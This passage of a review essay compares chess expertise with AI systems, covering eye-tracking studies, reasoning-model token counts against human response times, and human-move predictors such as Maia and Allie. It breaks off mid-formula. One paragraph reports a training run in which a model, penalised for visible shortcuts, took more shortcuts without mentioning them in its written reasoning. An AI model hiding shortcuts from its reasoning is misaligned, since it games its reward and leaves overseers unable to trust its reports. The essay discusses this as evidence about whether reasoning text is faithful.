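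Charness and colleagues (2001) then tested whether experts look at the relevant pieces. They asked 12 experts (mean Elo 2238) and 12 intermediate players (mean Elo 1786) to find the best move in five positions. Even in the first five fixations, the experts looked proportionally more often at pieces relevant to that move than the intermediate players did. Reingold and Charness later analysed the first ten seconds of such trials. Experts began with short fixations and soon moved to longer ones, which the researchers interpreted as a shift from taking in the position to working on it. Intermediate players were still making short fixations at the end of the ten seconds.

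Players might look at relevant pieces for other reasons, such as their being near a king or in a crowded part of the board. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, controlled for this by making two versions of each of eight problems, identical except that a bishop in one was a knight in the other. This put the best move in a different part of the board, so the region that mattered in one version was irrelevant in the other. In one problem, the best move changed from a rook checkmate on the left side to a knight move on the other side. Each player saw only one version of each problem.

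The 17 experts found the best move in 93 per cent of trials and the 24 novices in 52 per cent. Sheridan and Reingold analysed eye movements only from trials with a correct answer. On their first visit to a region, experts made an average of 2.19 fixations if it was relevant and 1.39 if it was not, compared with 2.05 and 1.98 for novices. In their first five fixations, experts clearly preferred the relevant region, while novices showed no preference. Both groups spent more time on the relevant region over the whole trial, but the experts found it sooner.

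This is good evidence that experts extract something about the best move almost at once, and it fits the view that they recognise patterns. It is weaker evidence about what they do next. The problems were also deliberately simple, and the analysis included only correct answers, so it covered only the half of the novices' trials that they could manage. Küchelmann and colleagues later used a real board instead of a screen, and players wore eye-tracking glasses while they solved checkmate problems of increasing length. The experts again made few fixations overall and directed more of them at the relevant areas and at the empty squares between pieces.

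### When a familiar move blocks a better one

Quick recognition can keep people from finding a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems such as measuring out 100 units of water using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3. The method is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After solving several problems this way, people were given jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and had to measure out 25. The practised method gives 42, but simply filling the 28-unit jug and pouring off 3 gives 25. Many people said problems like this were impossible, while people who had not practised the method solved them easily.

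Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied the Einstellung effect in chess in two 2008 papers, which Sheridan and Reingold (2013) summarise in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. In one of the two, *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić and colleagues gave strong players, from candidate masters to international masters, positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Many missed the better one. Their performance fell to the level of players three standard deviations weaker who saw a version with only the better solution.

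In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, the same researchers recorded the eye movements of experts who were asked to find the fastest win in a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The experts found the longer mate and said they were looking for something quicker, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the mate they had already found. Another group of experts found the shorter mate in a slightly changed position where the familiar one no longer worked. This shows that the familiar mate had kept the first group from finding the shorter one, which was not too hard for players of their strength.

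Sheridan and Reingold wanted a single position in which some players would fall for the familiar move and others would not. They tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on four experimental problems mixed in with eight others. Each of the four seemed to allow a standard checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it. In the first problem, the familiar move, a bishop check, still improved White's position, but a quiet knight move elsewhere was better. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder.

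Experts first looked at the tempting corner after 0.4 seconds on average, and novices after 0.7. In the first problem, eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar bishop check. The researchers divided each trial into quarters and measured the share of time players spent looking at the corner. Experts and novices who chose the familiar move kept looking there throughout, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away. In the blunder problems, all the experts and most novices rejected the familiar move, and both groups looked away from it over time.

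The eye movements suggest that a familiar idea holds a player's attention and so prevents the discovery of a better one. The continued looking may also be partly a result of the choice, since a player who has decided on a move will look at it. The interviews afterwards give some support to this second explanation. Of the 16 players who chose the bishop check, six had not ruled out that it led to checkmate, and the rest thought that it improved White's position. The blunders, by contrast, gave players a reason to drop the idea. The earlier experiment is stronger evidence that the familiar idea blocks the better one, because removing the familiar mate let experts find the other one. The finding about who looked away comes from one position, with eight or nine players in each group.

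The study also shows that similar total looking times can hide different viewing patterns. Across the four problems, experts spent 62 per cent of their time on the tempting corner and novices 63 per cent. But experts visited it 27 times for 2.4 seconds on average, and novices visited it 18 times for 3.4 seconds. Some experts who had found the better move said they went back to the corner to see how that move would affect the pieces there. A machine that matched people only on the share of time spent in a region could be doing something quite different from any of them.

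### Thinking aloud and the dispute over search

De Groot's think-aloud records are the oldest process measure in chess. According to Küchelmann and colleagues, his participants included six grandmasters, four players of candidate-master strength, two Dutch women's champions and ten club players in two grades. He expected the grandmasters to plan longer sequences of moves, but they did not search more than the weaker players.

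The result has been influential, even though groups this small could easily fail to show a moderate difference in how far players searched. The method is also biased, because people can describe a line of moves as they calculate it but have no steps to report when a move simply occurs to them. A master who calculates faster than he can speak will also leave some of the calculation out. The protocols are therefore fair evidence that masters do not win by searching vastly more, but they are a poor guide to what masters do instead.

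Chase and Simon filled that gap with recognition, and Holding with better search and evaluation. Both sides later studied fast games, reasoning that a player short of time has to rely more on recognition. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search in time-constrained expert problem solving*, examined Kasparov's simultaneous games against several strong opponents. He had much less time per move than in a tournament but played only slightly below his usual rating, and they concluded that recognition contributes more than look-ahead. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, had a computer check grandmaster games and found more and larger errors in rapid games than in slow ones, so extra time to think evidently helps grandmasters too.

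The two findings are compatible. A grandmaster can look several moves ahead in a few seconds, so time pressure does not remove search. Search also draws on recognition. An experiment on speed alone is therefore unlikely to separate search from recognition.

### Response times and token counts

Some AI systems also spend longer on some problems than on others. Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate text before they answer, and they can write more of it when a problem needs it. Researchers usually measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than timing the model in seconds. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the time taken depends more on the hardware than on how much work the model does.

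De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and models the same problems, which were of seven types. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. Puzzles in which the solver must infer how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that for the main model, DeepSeek-R1, token counts and human response times correlated at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and at 0.97 across types.

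The higher figure is less informative because it rests on seven data points, and almost any measure of effort would put simple sums at one end and grid puzzles at the other. The correlation of 0.57 compares problems of the same type and accounts for about a third of the variation between them.

Shared difficulty could produce such a correlation by itself. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, essentially every model reasoned longer on harder items. *OckBench* (2025) reports the same general trend across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models, although token use varied widely on problems the models rarely solved. People also slow down on hard problems. If one student solves equations by algebra and another by trial and error, both would take longer on the harder equations, so their times would correlate even though their methods have little in common.

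In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning tokens help a model solve the tasks. They varied the length of the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed it entirely. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more on harder problems because their training examples do so, even though they don't need the extra text.

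Hu and Wang replied with a similar experiment on GPT-OSS-120B and its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The correlations with human times stayed almost the same at every setting, which they took as a sign of something fixed during training. But they had also noted that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the effort setting didn't change the length of the reasoning. The setting barely changed the length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so the stable correlations are weak evidence for their interpretation.

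Their analysis of the arithmetic problems is more useful. They compared easier and harder versions of a sum, such as adding two numbers or three, or adding without or with a carry. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. People were reliably slower with a carry when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more tokens for carries in digits. Such a specific match is harder to explain by overall difficulty than a general correlation is. But an effect that is significant in one format and not in the other doesn't establish that the effect differs between formats, and the smaller model did not reproduce the pattern.

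In earlier work that Hu and Wang describe, models trained to imitate the written solutions of reasoning models kept the long format, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If the correlation came only from copying training examples that gave long solutions to hard problems, imitation should have preserved more of it.

In their replies to critics, de Varda and colleagues defended the finding at the rational level rather than the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, this means the resemblance is closer to what the problems demand than to the steps people or models take. The position is reasonable, but taking it means giving up most of the claim that their processes are similar.

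In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to rule out the possibility that a model might learn which forms of logical argument are hard and write more whenever it meets one. Arthur therefore used 160 problems without such formal cues, in which the solver picks the better explanation for two events. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The solver must choose between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The official answer is the phone.

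Each of the study's 120 participants answered 40 of the problems. Longer problems took longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing tokens with response times. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, which was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Averaging many runs of GPT-OSS-20B raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single run is a noisy measure of a model's effort.

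Controlling for length does not control for difficulty, and the errors in this study suggest that the same problems were hard for people and for the models. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on those it missed. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models reason about the problems and have not memorised the answers, but the errors may also come from how the problems were made. The dataset's makers produced wrong explanations by minimally editing right ones, then kept the pairs that an earlier language model was worst at telling apart. Some of these, such as the one about Alec's phone, could plausibly make a person hesitate too. A stricter analysis would test whether token counts still tracked response times among problems that equal shares of people got right.

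### Changes from layer to layer

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. It can't take extra layers over a hard question, but it may settle on an answer earlier or later in the series. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, measured this with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at each layer into the prediction the model would make if processing stopped there. They used questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for instance, but Chicago is much larger. At each layer they calculated

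Δ = log p(correct answer) − log p(tempting answer)

so a negative value means that the model leans towards Chicago.

One of their measures is the layer from which the model prefers the correct answer through the final layer. Another is the size of its change of mind, which counts only the recovery of Δ up to zero. If Δ falls to −2 in a middle layer and ends at +1, the change of mind is 2. If Δ never goes below zero, the change of mind is zero.

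Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer. On questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, favoured the tempting answer in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the wrong answer throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one throughout. The shift from the tempting answer to the correct one did not differ as expected between logical arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. This is a difficulty for the comparison with people, because belief and logic compete strongly in people judging such arguments. Later layers also do not always improve the answer. On some puzzles, the chess network Leela finds the right move in its middle layers but later overrides it.

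Hu and colleagues then compared 18 language models and two vision models with people's accuracy, response times and signs of hesitation while answering. In one task, 56 people typed the names of capitals while a program logged every keystroke, including deletions. In another, people moved a mouse towards an animal's category, and the path showed whether they had first headed for the wrong one, such as "fish" for a whale. Adding measures from across a model's layers often predicted the human data better than using its final output alone.

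That comparison with the final output partly controls for shared difficulty, because models are usually less confident in their final answers to hard questions. But it does not remove every common cause. For example, writers rarely mention some capitals, so both people and models have had less chance to learn them. Hu and colleagues suggest only that similar properties of a question may help or hinder both. The effect of model size is also consistent with shared difficulty. Medium-sized models switched answers the most, perhaps because the questions were neither too hard nor too easy for them, and larger models did not always predict human behaviour better.

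### Written reasoning as a report of the process

A reasoning model's text looks like a think-aloud protocol, but treating it as one requires more than showing that the text affects the answer. The text may affect the answer without describing how the model reached it.

The evidence that step-by-step reasoning affects a model's answer is mixed. Removing it made little difference in most of the tasks that Vankov and colleagues tried. But *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) reports that it can make models worse at tasks where deliberation also makes people worse. Difficulty alone would not predict this parallel, because the problems stay the same and only the amount of deliberation changes. Still, the harm could have different causes in people and in models.

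Written reasoning can improve a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Arthur cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens could replace written reasoning on some tasks, and others in which garbled or mixed-language text still improved answers. De Varda told MIT News that models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He infers that the real computation probably takes place in a non-linguistic form.

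Training can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers comparing a model with people therefore have only weak evidence that it took no shortcuts if its written reasoning mentions none, especially when nobody outside the company knows how it trained the model.

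People's reports of their own thinking are imperfect too, as de Varda and colleagues pointed out in defence of their measure. Experts in the Einstellung experiment said they were searching for a faster mate while their eyes stayed on the old one. They were presumably sincere, and only the eye tracker revealed the discrepancy. A model's written reasoning needs a similar independent check. If a model writes that it rejected a move because of a certain defender, researchers can remove the defender and see whether the model now chooses the move. If it still rejects the move, the stated reason was not the one that mattered, but choosing the move would not prove that the model followed the steps it wrote.

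### Why attention weights are not gaze

Transformers use a mechanism called attention, and its weights, drawn over a chessboard, can look much like a map of a player's fixations. People are more likely to compare the two because of the name. In each layer, several units called attention heads combine information from different parts of the input. For each part, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the parts it can draw on, then computes the weighted sum of their information.

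Gaze is informative because a person can point the fovea at only one place at a time, and each fixation takes time the player could have spent on another part of the board. A transformer doesn't have this limit. Its attention heads work in parallel, often with very different weights, and averaging them gives a map that no single head used. It is also uncertain which square's information an attention weight reflects, because after the first layer the information stored at one square includes information from others. A high weight on a pawn's square may therefore pass on information about a distant rook.

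A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence. For example, a head might give a weight of 0.9 to a square whose stored vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a square whose vector has length 5. The first square adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second adds one of length 0.5, so the square with the smaller weight contributes more to the head's output. Later layers may amplify or cancel either contribution.

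Attention weights and human fixations could match closely just because both concentrate on the crowded area where the pieces attack one another. Sheridan and Reingold's swap of a bishop for a knight helps address this problem because it changes which region matters and leaves almost everything else in place. Researchers could give a network both versions, alter pieces in each region, and measure how much its move probabilities change. They would then know which parts of the board the network's choice depends on, which they cannot learn from its attention weights.

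## Predicting the moves people play

Altering the pieces and measuring how a network's move probabilities change would reveal more about people if the network tended to choose the moves people choose. Chess engines are a poor match because they look for the best move. Since 2020, researchers have trained networks on millions of human games to predict the next move of a player of a given strength. They score these networks by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the top prediction is the move the person played. The highest score on a test set used for several systems is 57.1 per cent.

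### How Maia was made

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, started from the design of AlphaZero but trained the policy network to predict the move a human made instead of the best move. Their system, Maia, is a set of nine networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games on Lichess, a free chess site, in which both players belonged to its band.

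Maia also leaves out search. AlphaZero improves on its network's initial assessment of a position with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, concentrates on the promising ones and averages how well they turn out. Maia passes the board and the previous 12 half-moves, six by each player, through its network once and predicts the legal move with the highest probability.

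The test used 10,000 new games from each band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the first ten half-moves, which players have often memorized, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band. They compared Maia with Stockfish, a leading engine, at 15 limits on how far it could search. Limiting search is the usual way to weaken an engine for human opponents. They also tested eight versions of Leela, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, from different stages of Leela's training.

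| System | Accuracy | Effect of the human player's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited depth | 33–41% | Every version does better on stronger players |
| Leela, various stages | Up to 46% | Little effect for any one version |
| Maia | 46–53% | Each network does best near its own band |

The version of Stockfish that searched deepest best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Limiting an engine's search depth makes it lose more often but doesn't lead it to make the same mistakes as a club player.

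The last column is better evidence for Maia than its overall score. The network for players rated 1900 predicted 52.9 per cent of those players' moves but only 46 per cent of the moves of players rated 1100. If it had learned only which moves are good, Maia would not need its other eight networks to predict weaker players well. Adding a small search of ten simulated continuations lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and removing the recent moves from its input lowered it by about 3.

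### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions for the same position could be inconsistent from one rating band to the next. The network for one band might predict the right move, the next a blunder and the one after that the right move again, though people rarely improve that way. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine with a single network that takes the current board and both players' ratings as input. The probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with about 1 per cent for the original networks. Changing the player's own rating altered up to 22 per cent of its predictions, while changing the opponent's altered at most 6 per cent.

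*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) treats a game as a text in which each move is a word. Its system, Allie, is a transformer trained on 91 million blitz games, in which players usually have three to five minutes for all their moves. Allie uses the players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, how long the player will think about it and who will win. It can also resign, and did so in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1 per cent of the others.

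*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a model that again takes board positions as input. It is a transformer whose units are the 64 squares, covering the current position and the seven before it. An added component adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another, so a rook's square can draw mainly on the squares along its rank and file. Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on the test set that Zhang and colleagues had made for Allie, which contains 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022.

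| System | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Nine networks; the one nearest the player's rating predicts | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One network, given the board and both ratings | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General language model, continuing a written game record | 53.7% |
| Allie | Transformer, given the sequence of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | The same, with about 50 simulated continuations per move | 55.9% |
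| Maia-3 | Transformer, given the squares of the last eight positions | 57.1% |

The margin of error is about 0.1 points in each row, so sampling error cannot explain most of the gaps. Differences in training may explain some of them. Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which allow more time than blitz, so a blitz test puts it at a disadvantage against Allie and Maia-3. A small model can score about as well as a much larger one. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, scored 55.4 per cent, close to the score of Allie, which has 355 million.

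Including recent moves also improves prediction. In the 5-million-parameter Maia-3, adding the seven previous positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, though going back 31 positions brought no further gain. Tang and colleagues had left this history out of Maia-2, reasoning that the current position contains everything a player needs to choose a move and that, anecdotally, history has little if any effect on people's choices.

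*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a much larger effect of move history and also tests the effect of the clock. Given only the board and the ratings, the Otter network matched 47.61 per cent of moves. Adding the last 20 moves of the game raised this to 52.85 per cent, and adding the type of game and the time remaining raised it to 55.23 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because Otter's test set consists of 1.1 million positions from rapid games, spread evenly over 11 rating bands and including the openings. The paper claims an advantage of about two percentage points over Maia-2, but it takes Maia-2's score from the original Maia-2 paper and does not run Maia-2 on the same positions.

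The size of the history effect is also doubtful. Otter's board-only version scored more than five points below the published figure for Maia-2, which doesn't use history either, so the added moves may partly make up for the model's poor use of the board position. History and clock together added 12.6 points in the first ten half-moves, even though the position at that stage almost determines which moves led to it. Monroe and colleagues started from a stronger network and found a gain of 1.4 points, which is probably a better guide for positions after the opening. The clock's contribution is easier to believe, because it was between 2.1 and 2.5 points in every rating band and people would be expected to choose differently when they are short of time.

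### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models can predict human moves with the same accuracy but differ greatly in how well they predict human errors. Suppose that people face 1,000 positions and play the engine's best move in 600 of them. Model A always predicts the engine's best move, so it scores 60 per cent. Model B correctly predicts 450 of those 600 moves and 150 of the other 400, so it also scores 60 per cent. Because B predicts three in eight of the departures from the best move and A predicts none, only B could be used to warn a player or a coach about an error.

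Some of the 400 moves will be harmless, since the second-best move is often nearly as good. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore graded human moves by how much they reduced the player's chance of winning. Maia and Leela both predicted worse moves less accurately, but almost every Maia network was more accurate than every Leela version at every grade, including blunders, so Maia resembles Model B more than Model A. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 usually gave the played move a higher probability than the original Maia did, and that the improvement was clearest for errors and blunders.

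Even so, top predictions understate how often people make mistakes. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and considers this a limitation of all such models. If 60 of 100 players find the right move and the other 40 split equally among four mistakes, the best single prediction is still the right move. A good model would assign a probability of 10 per cent to each mistake, so researchers interested in errors should look at all the probabilities.

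McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network was right 67.7 per cent of the time from the board alone, and 71.7 per cent when it also received information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation. Maia's predictions did far worse. For positions that many people had reached, a larger network judged with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. These networks predict when people will blunder, but they do not represent any of the steps that lead to the blunder.

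### From matching moves to matching methods

How accurately a model predicts people's moves doesn't measure how similar its process is to theirs. Maia matches about half the moves of players who calculate, yet it runs no search. Its accuracy fell when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added one, even though De Groot's think-aloud records show that players look ahead. The added search looked for winning continuations, while a person's search is narrower and often mistaken, so the two can lead to different moves. Tang and colleagues note that a suitably constrained search can improve prediction. Maia might also do some look-ahead within its layers.

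Search does help predict the moves of very strong players. Allie predicted players rated 2300 and above better with search than without it. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, had Stockfish search and score the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, then trained a small network to use those scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The scores helped most when they showed that Maia-3's first choice was a mistake and the player had avoided it. Carlson interprets this to mean that expert play consists of recognition, which Maia-3 supplies, and calculation, which Stockfish supplies.

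The interpretation is plausible for these players, but the evidence does not establish how they find their moves. When Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela, which searches quite differently, the improvement in predictions was almost the same for players rated 2800 to 3000. Information about which moves are good apparently improved the predictions, however an engine obtained it. Elite players may well find those moves by calculating, but not necessarily the way either engine does. Blitz positions from players rated below 2800 had no engine scores, so the study cannot show whether search would help predict weaker players' moves.

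Carlson removed computer accounts and accounts that had broken the site's rules, which together had made up between 76 and 98 per cent of the data above a rating of 3000. If some people who secretly used engines remained, engine scores would predict their moves because those moves came from an engine. A parallel experiment in the board game Go makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because search scores also improved predictions of professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman programs.

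GPT-3.5's result shows even more clearly that a system's method can't be inferred from its score. OpenAI did not build it to play chess, and Zhang and colleagues included it only for context. It works by continuing a written list of moves, yet it predicted people's moves better than Maia or Maia-2, which researchers had designed for that purpose. Its training text may have contained many games. The systems differ widely in their input and design, but their scores all fall within six points of one another. They were all trained on human games, and the regularities in those games may account for much of the agreement, as English spelling accounted for the pulses from Pylyshyn's box.

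Accuracy can also miss large differences in playing strength. Zhang and colleagues had Maia and versions of Allie play a total of 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it, but the two versions' overall accuracies were 55.7 and 55.9 per cent. This is partly because the accuracies cover players of all strengths. Another reason is that a single blunder can lose a game that contains forty sound moves, but it barely affects a measure that counts every move equally.

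Allie's predictions of thinking time show that a model can learn a process measure as just another output. The predictions correlated at 0.697 with the time people took, more strongly than reasoning models' token counts did on average within a type of problem. But Allie learned to predict those times from clock records, and it makes each prediction in a single pass through the network, whether the predicted time is long or short. The version with search does more computation when the predicted time is longer, but only because its programmers made the number of simulated continuations proportional to that time.

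All these accuracies come from games much like the ones the networks learned from. Zhang and colleagues also tested Allie on games made of random legal moves. Its top choice was legal in 99.9 per cent of those positions, and in 96.6 per cent of those where the king was in check. Allie had evidently learned something about the rules, not just which moves are common. The test does not show whether Allie would still choose moves as people do in such positions, because no people had played them.

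### How predictable people are

Nobody knows the highest score a model could reach, so 57.1 per cent is hard to judge. Tang and colleagues put the limit far below 100 per cent, because even the same player will not always make the same decision in the same position. Suppose that 40 per cent of players at some level choose one move in a position, 35 per cent choose a second and 25 per cent choose a third. A model that knows only the position and the level can then be right at most 40 per cent of the time.

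The human-human baseline is lower still. Two players drawn at random from that group will choose the same move with probability

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345

so they agree in about 35 per cent of cases, while a model that always names the most popular move is right in 40 per cent. A model can therefore match people more often than they match one another, simply because it predicts the favourite and does not vary. To calculate such a baseline, researchers need many people in the same position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the positions that recur are almost all from the beginning or the end of the game, so middle games, where much of the thinking happens, mostly lack one.

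Monroe and colleagues suspect that prediction is already close to its limit for weaker players, whose play is simple to model but inconsistent. Accuracy for these players seems to level off at around 50 per cent. Larger networks improved predictions much more for strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to work out. The plateau is indirect evidence of a limit, since it may also reflect what information the networks receive. Recent moves helped most at low ratings, and Monroe and colleagues think this is because they reveal something about the player.

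Models of individual players support that explanation, because some of the apparent randomness in a group comes from stable differences between its members. Carlson describes work by McIlroy-Young and others in which training Maia further on one person's games raised its accuracy for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points. This took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the adjusted network was often worse than the original. A later method, Maia4All, starts from the profiles of similar players and needs only about 20 games. Carlson's own system describes each player by 32 numbers. Adding these numbers improved predictions most for players rated 1000 to 1250 and least for those near 2500, perhaps because weaker players choose among a wider range of moves. Even in the 1000 to 1250 group, however, they reduced the prediction error by at most about 1.4 per cent.

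So the limit depends on which players the model describes and how much information it has about them. A network for "players rated 1500" may predict a mixture of habits that no single player has. Newell warned of this danger in averaging over methods.

### A standard for explicit models

A network's accuracy can show that an explicit theory of people's choices is incomplete, even if it reveals little about how people choose. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, argue that networks trained on human choices are not theories of cognition, because they specify no mechanism. Such networks can instead estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could achieve given how variable people are. If a theory that specifies the steps predicts choices much less accurately than this estimate, it is missing a regularity in human behaviour.

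In four-in-a-row, a simpler game than chess, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to connect four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through, but it is simple enough for researchers to model explicitly how people plan their moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues developed such a model, and *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) describes and extends it.

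The model scores positions with a heuristic. It counts patterns that could grow into four in a row, such as two connected pieces with empty squares around them, multiplies each count by a weight and adds a preference for the centre. It then searches the most promising line first. Suppose two candidate moves score 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines the opponent's replies to the first move, and one of them lowers that move's score to 0.3. The second move now has the higher score, so the model examines the replies to it next. It discards low-scoring moves as it searches. To produce humanlike mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and ignores some patterns at random, as a person might overlook them.

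Each of these parts is a claim about people that an experiment can test. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to players' moves and found that the fitted search grew deeper as players gained expertise, a difference that de Groot had not found in chess. Other researchers have used the model to study which part of planning differs between groups. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* applies it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) uses a version that searches about five moves deep to represent experienced players, and compares it with a model of how people approach an unfamiliar game. A network that only predicts moves has no separate settings for depth of search or lapses of attention.

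Kuperwajs and colleagues obtained 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million people who played four-in-a-row on a phone app. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on 90 per cent of the games, until larger networks stopped predicting noticeably better. On games kept back for testing, the largest network correctly predicted 41.71 per cent of moves and the planning model 34.88 per cent. Researchers had already tested the planning model extensively, so the gap of nearly seven percentage points was informative.

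To find out what was wrong with the model, Kuperwajs and colleagues sorted positions by how much its predictions differed from the network's, looked through the worst cases by hand and tried to explain them. Comparing the model directly with people's moves would not have revealed the problem, because most positions after the opening occur only once, and when the model fails to predict a move, the player may have made a careless mistake. The network's probabilities draw on many similar positions, which averages out much of this noise.

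A minor fault was that the model did not share people's habit of opening in a corner, especially the upper left, which has no strategic purpose. More importantly, when the opponent was about to win, the model often missed the blocking move and played an attractive attacking move elsewhere, an error that people did not make systematically. A blocking move may create no promising pattern for the player, so the heuristic gave it a low score and the model discarded it before searching far enough to find that every other move lost. The heuristic and the discarding rule were each reasonable alone, but the researchers had not noticed how badly they worked together. Giving extra weight to immediate threats corrected many of these cases.

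A third idea, drawn from the network, was that people also respond to patterns that look promising but have no room left to become four in a row. Adding such patterns corrected the positions that had inspired the idea but did not improve the model's predictions overall. The researchers could use the network to find where the model went wrong, but they had to propose and test the reasons themselves. Their best revision closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network on the probability measure they used, so most of what the network had learned about people remains unexplained.

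The network's score is only an estimate of the noise ceiling. The network received only the current board. Information about the player, the clock and the earlier moves can improve prediction in chess, and with it the true limit for four-in-a-row might be higher than 41.71 per cent. An estimate may also not hold for new tasks. Oh and Gobet trained language models on choices from 160 psychology experiments and found that eight comparable models predicted new participants in those experiments about equally well, as if they had all reached a ceiling. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the gap between the best and worst models was almost nine times as large.

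## Looking inside chess networks

A network that predicts people's moves may explain little about people, but researchers can inspect every step it takes to reach a prediction. They can record its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), change some of them, and run the same position again, which nobody can do with a human player. Most of the detailed work has been on AlphaZero and Leela, which learned to win games rather than to imitate people.

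### Three ways to examine a network

Probing tests whether a concept can be read from the activations. To test for the concept of still having both bishops, researchers run thousands of positions through the network, record the activations at one layer, and use a simple program to label each position yes or no. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the yes positions and low for the others, and test it on new positions. If it works, that layer holds the information in an accessible form, although the network may not use it. The pieces on the board already determine the answer, so a layer can only make it easier to extract. To see what training contributed, researchers run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network and compare the results.

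Activation patching tests whether a change in the activations changes the move. Researchers start with a position in which the network plays the right move. They make a near-copy, for example by removing one pawn, in which that move no longer works, and run both through the network. Then they run the original once more, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square with those from the near-copy. If the right move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on the information at that square. In a simpler variant, ablation, researchers replace activations with zeros. The usual measure is the change in the log odds of the right move,

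ln(p / (1 − p))

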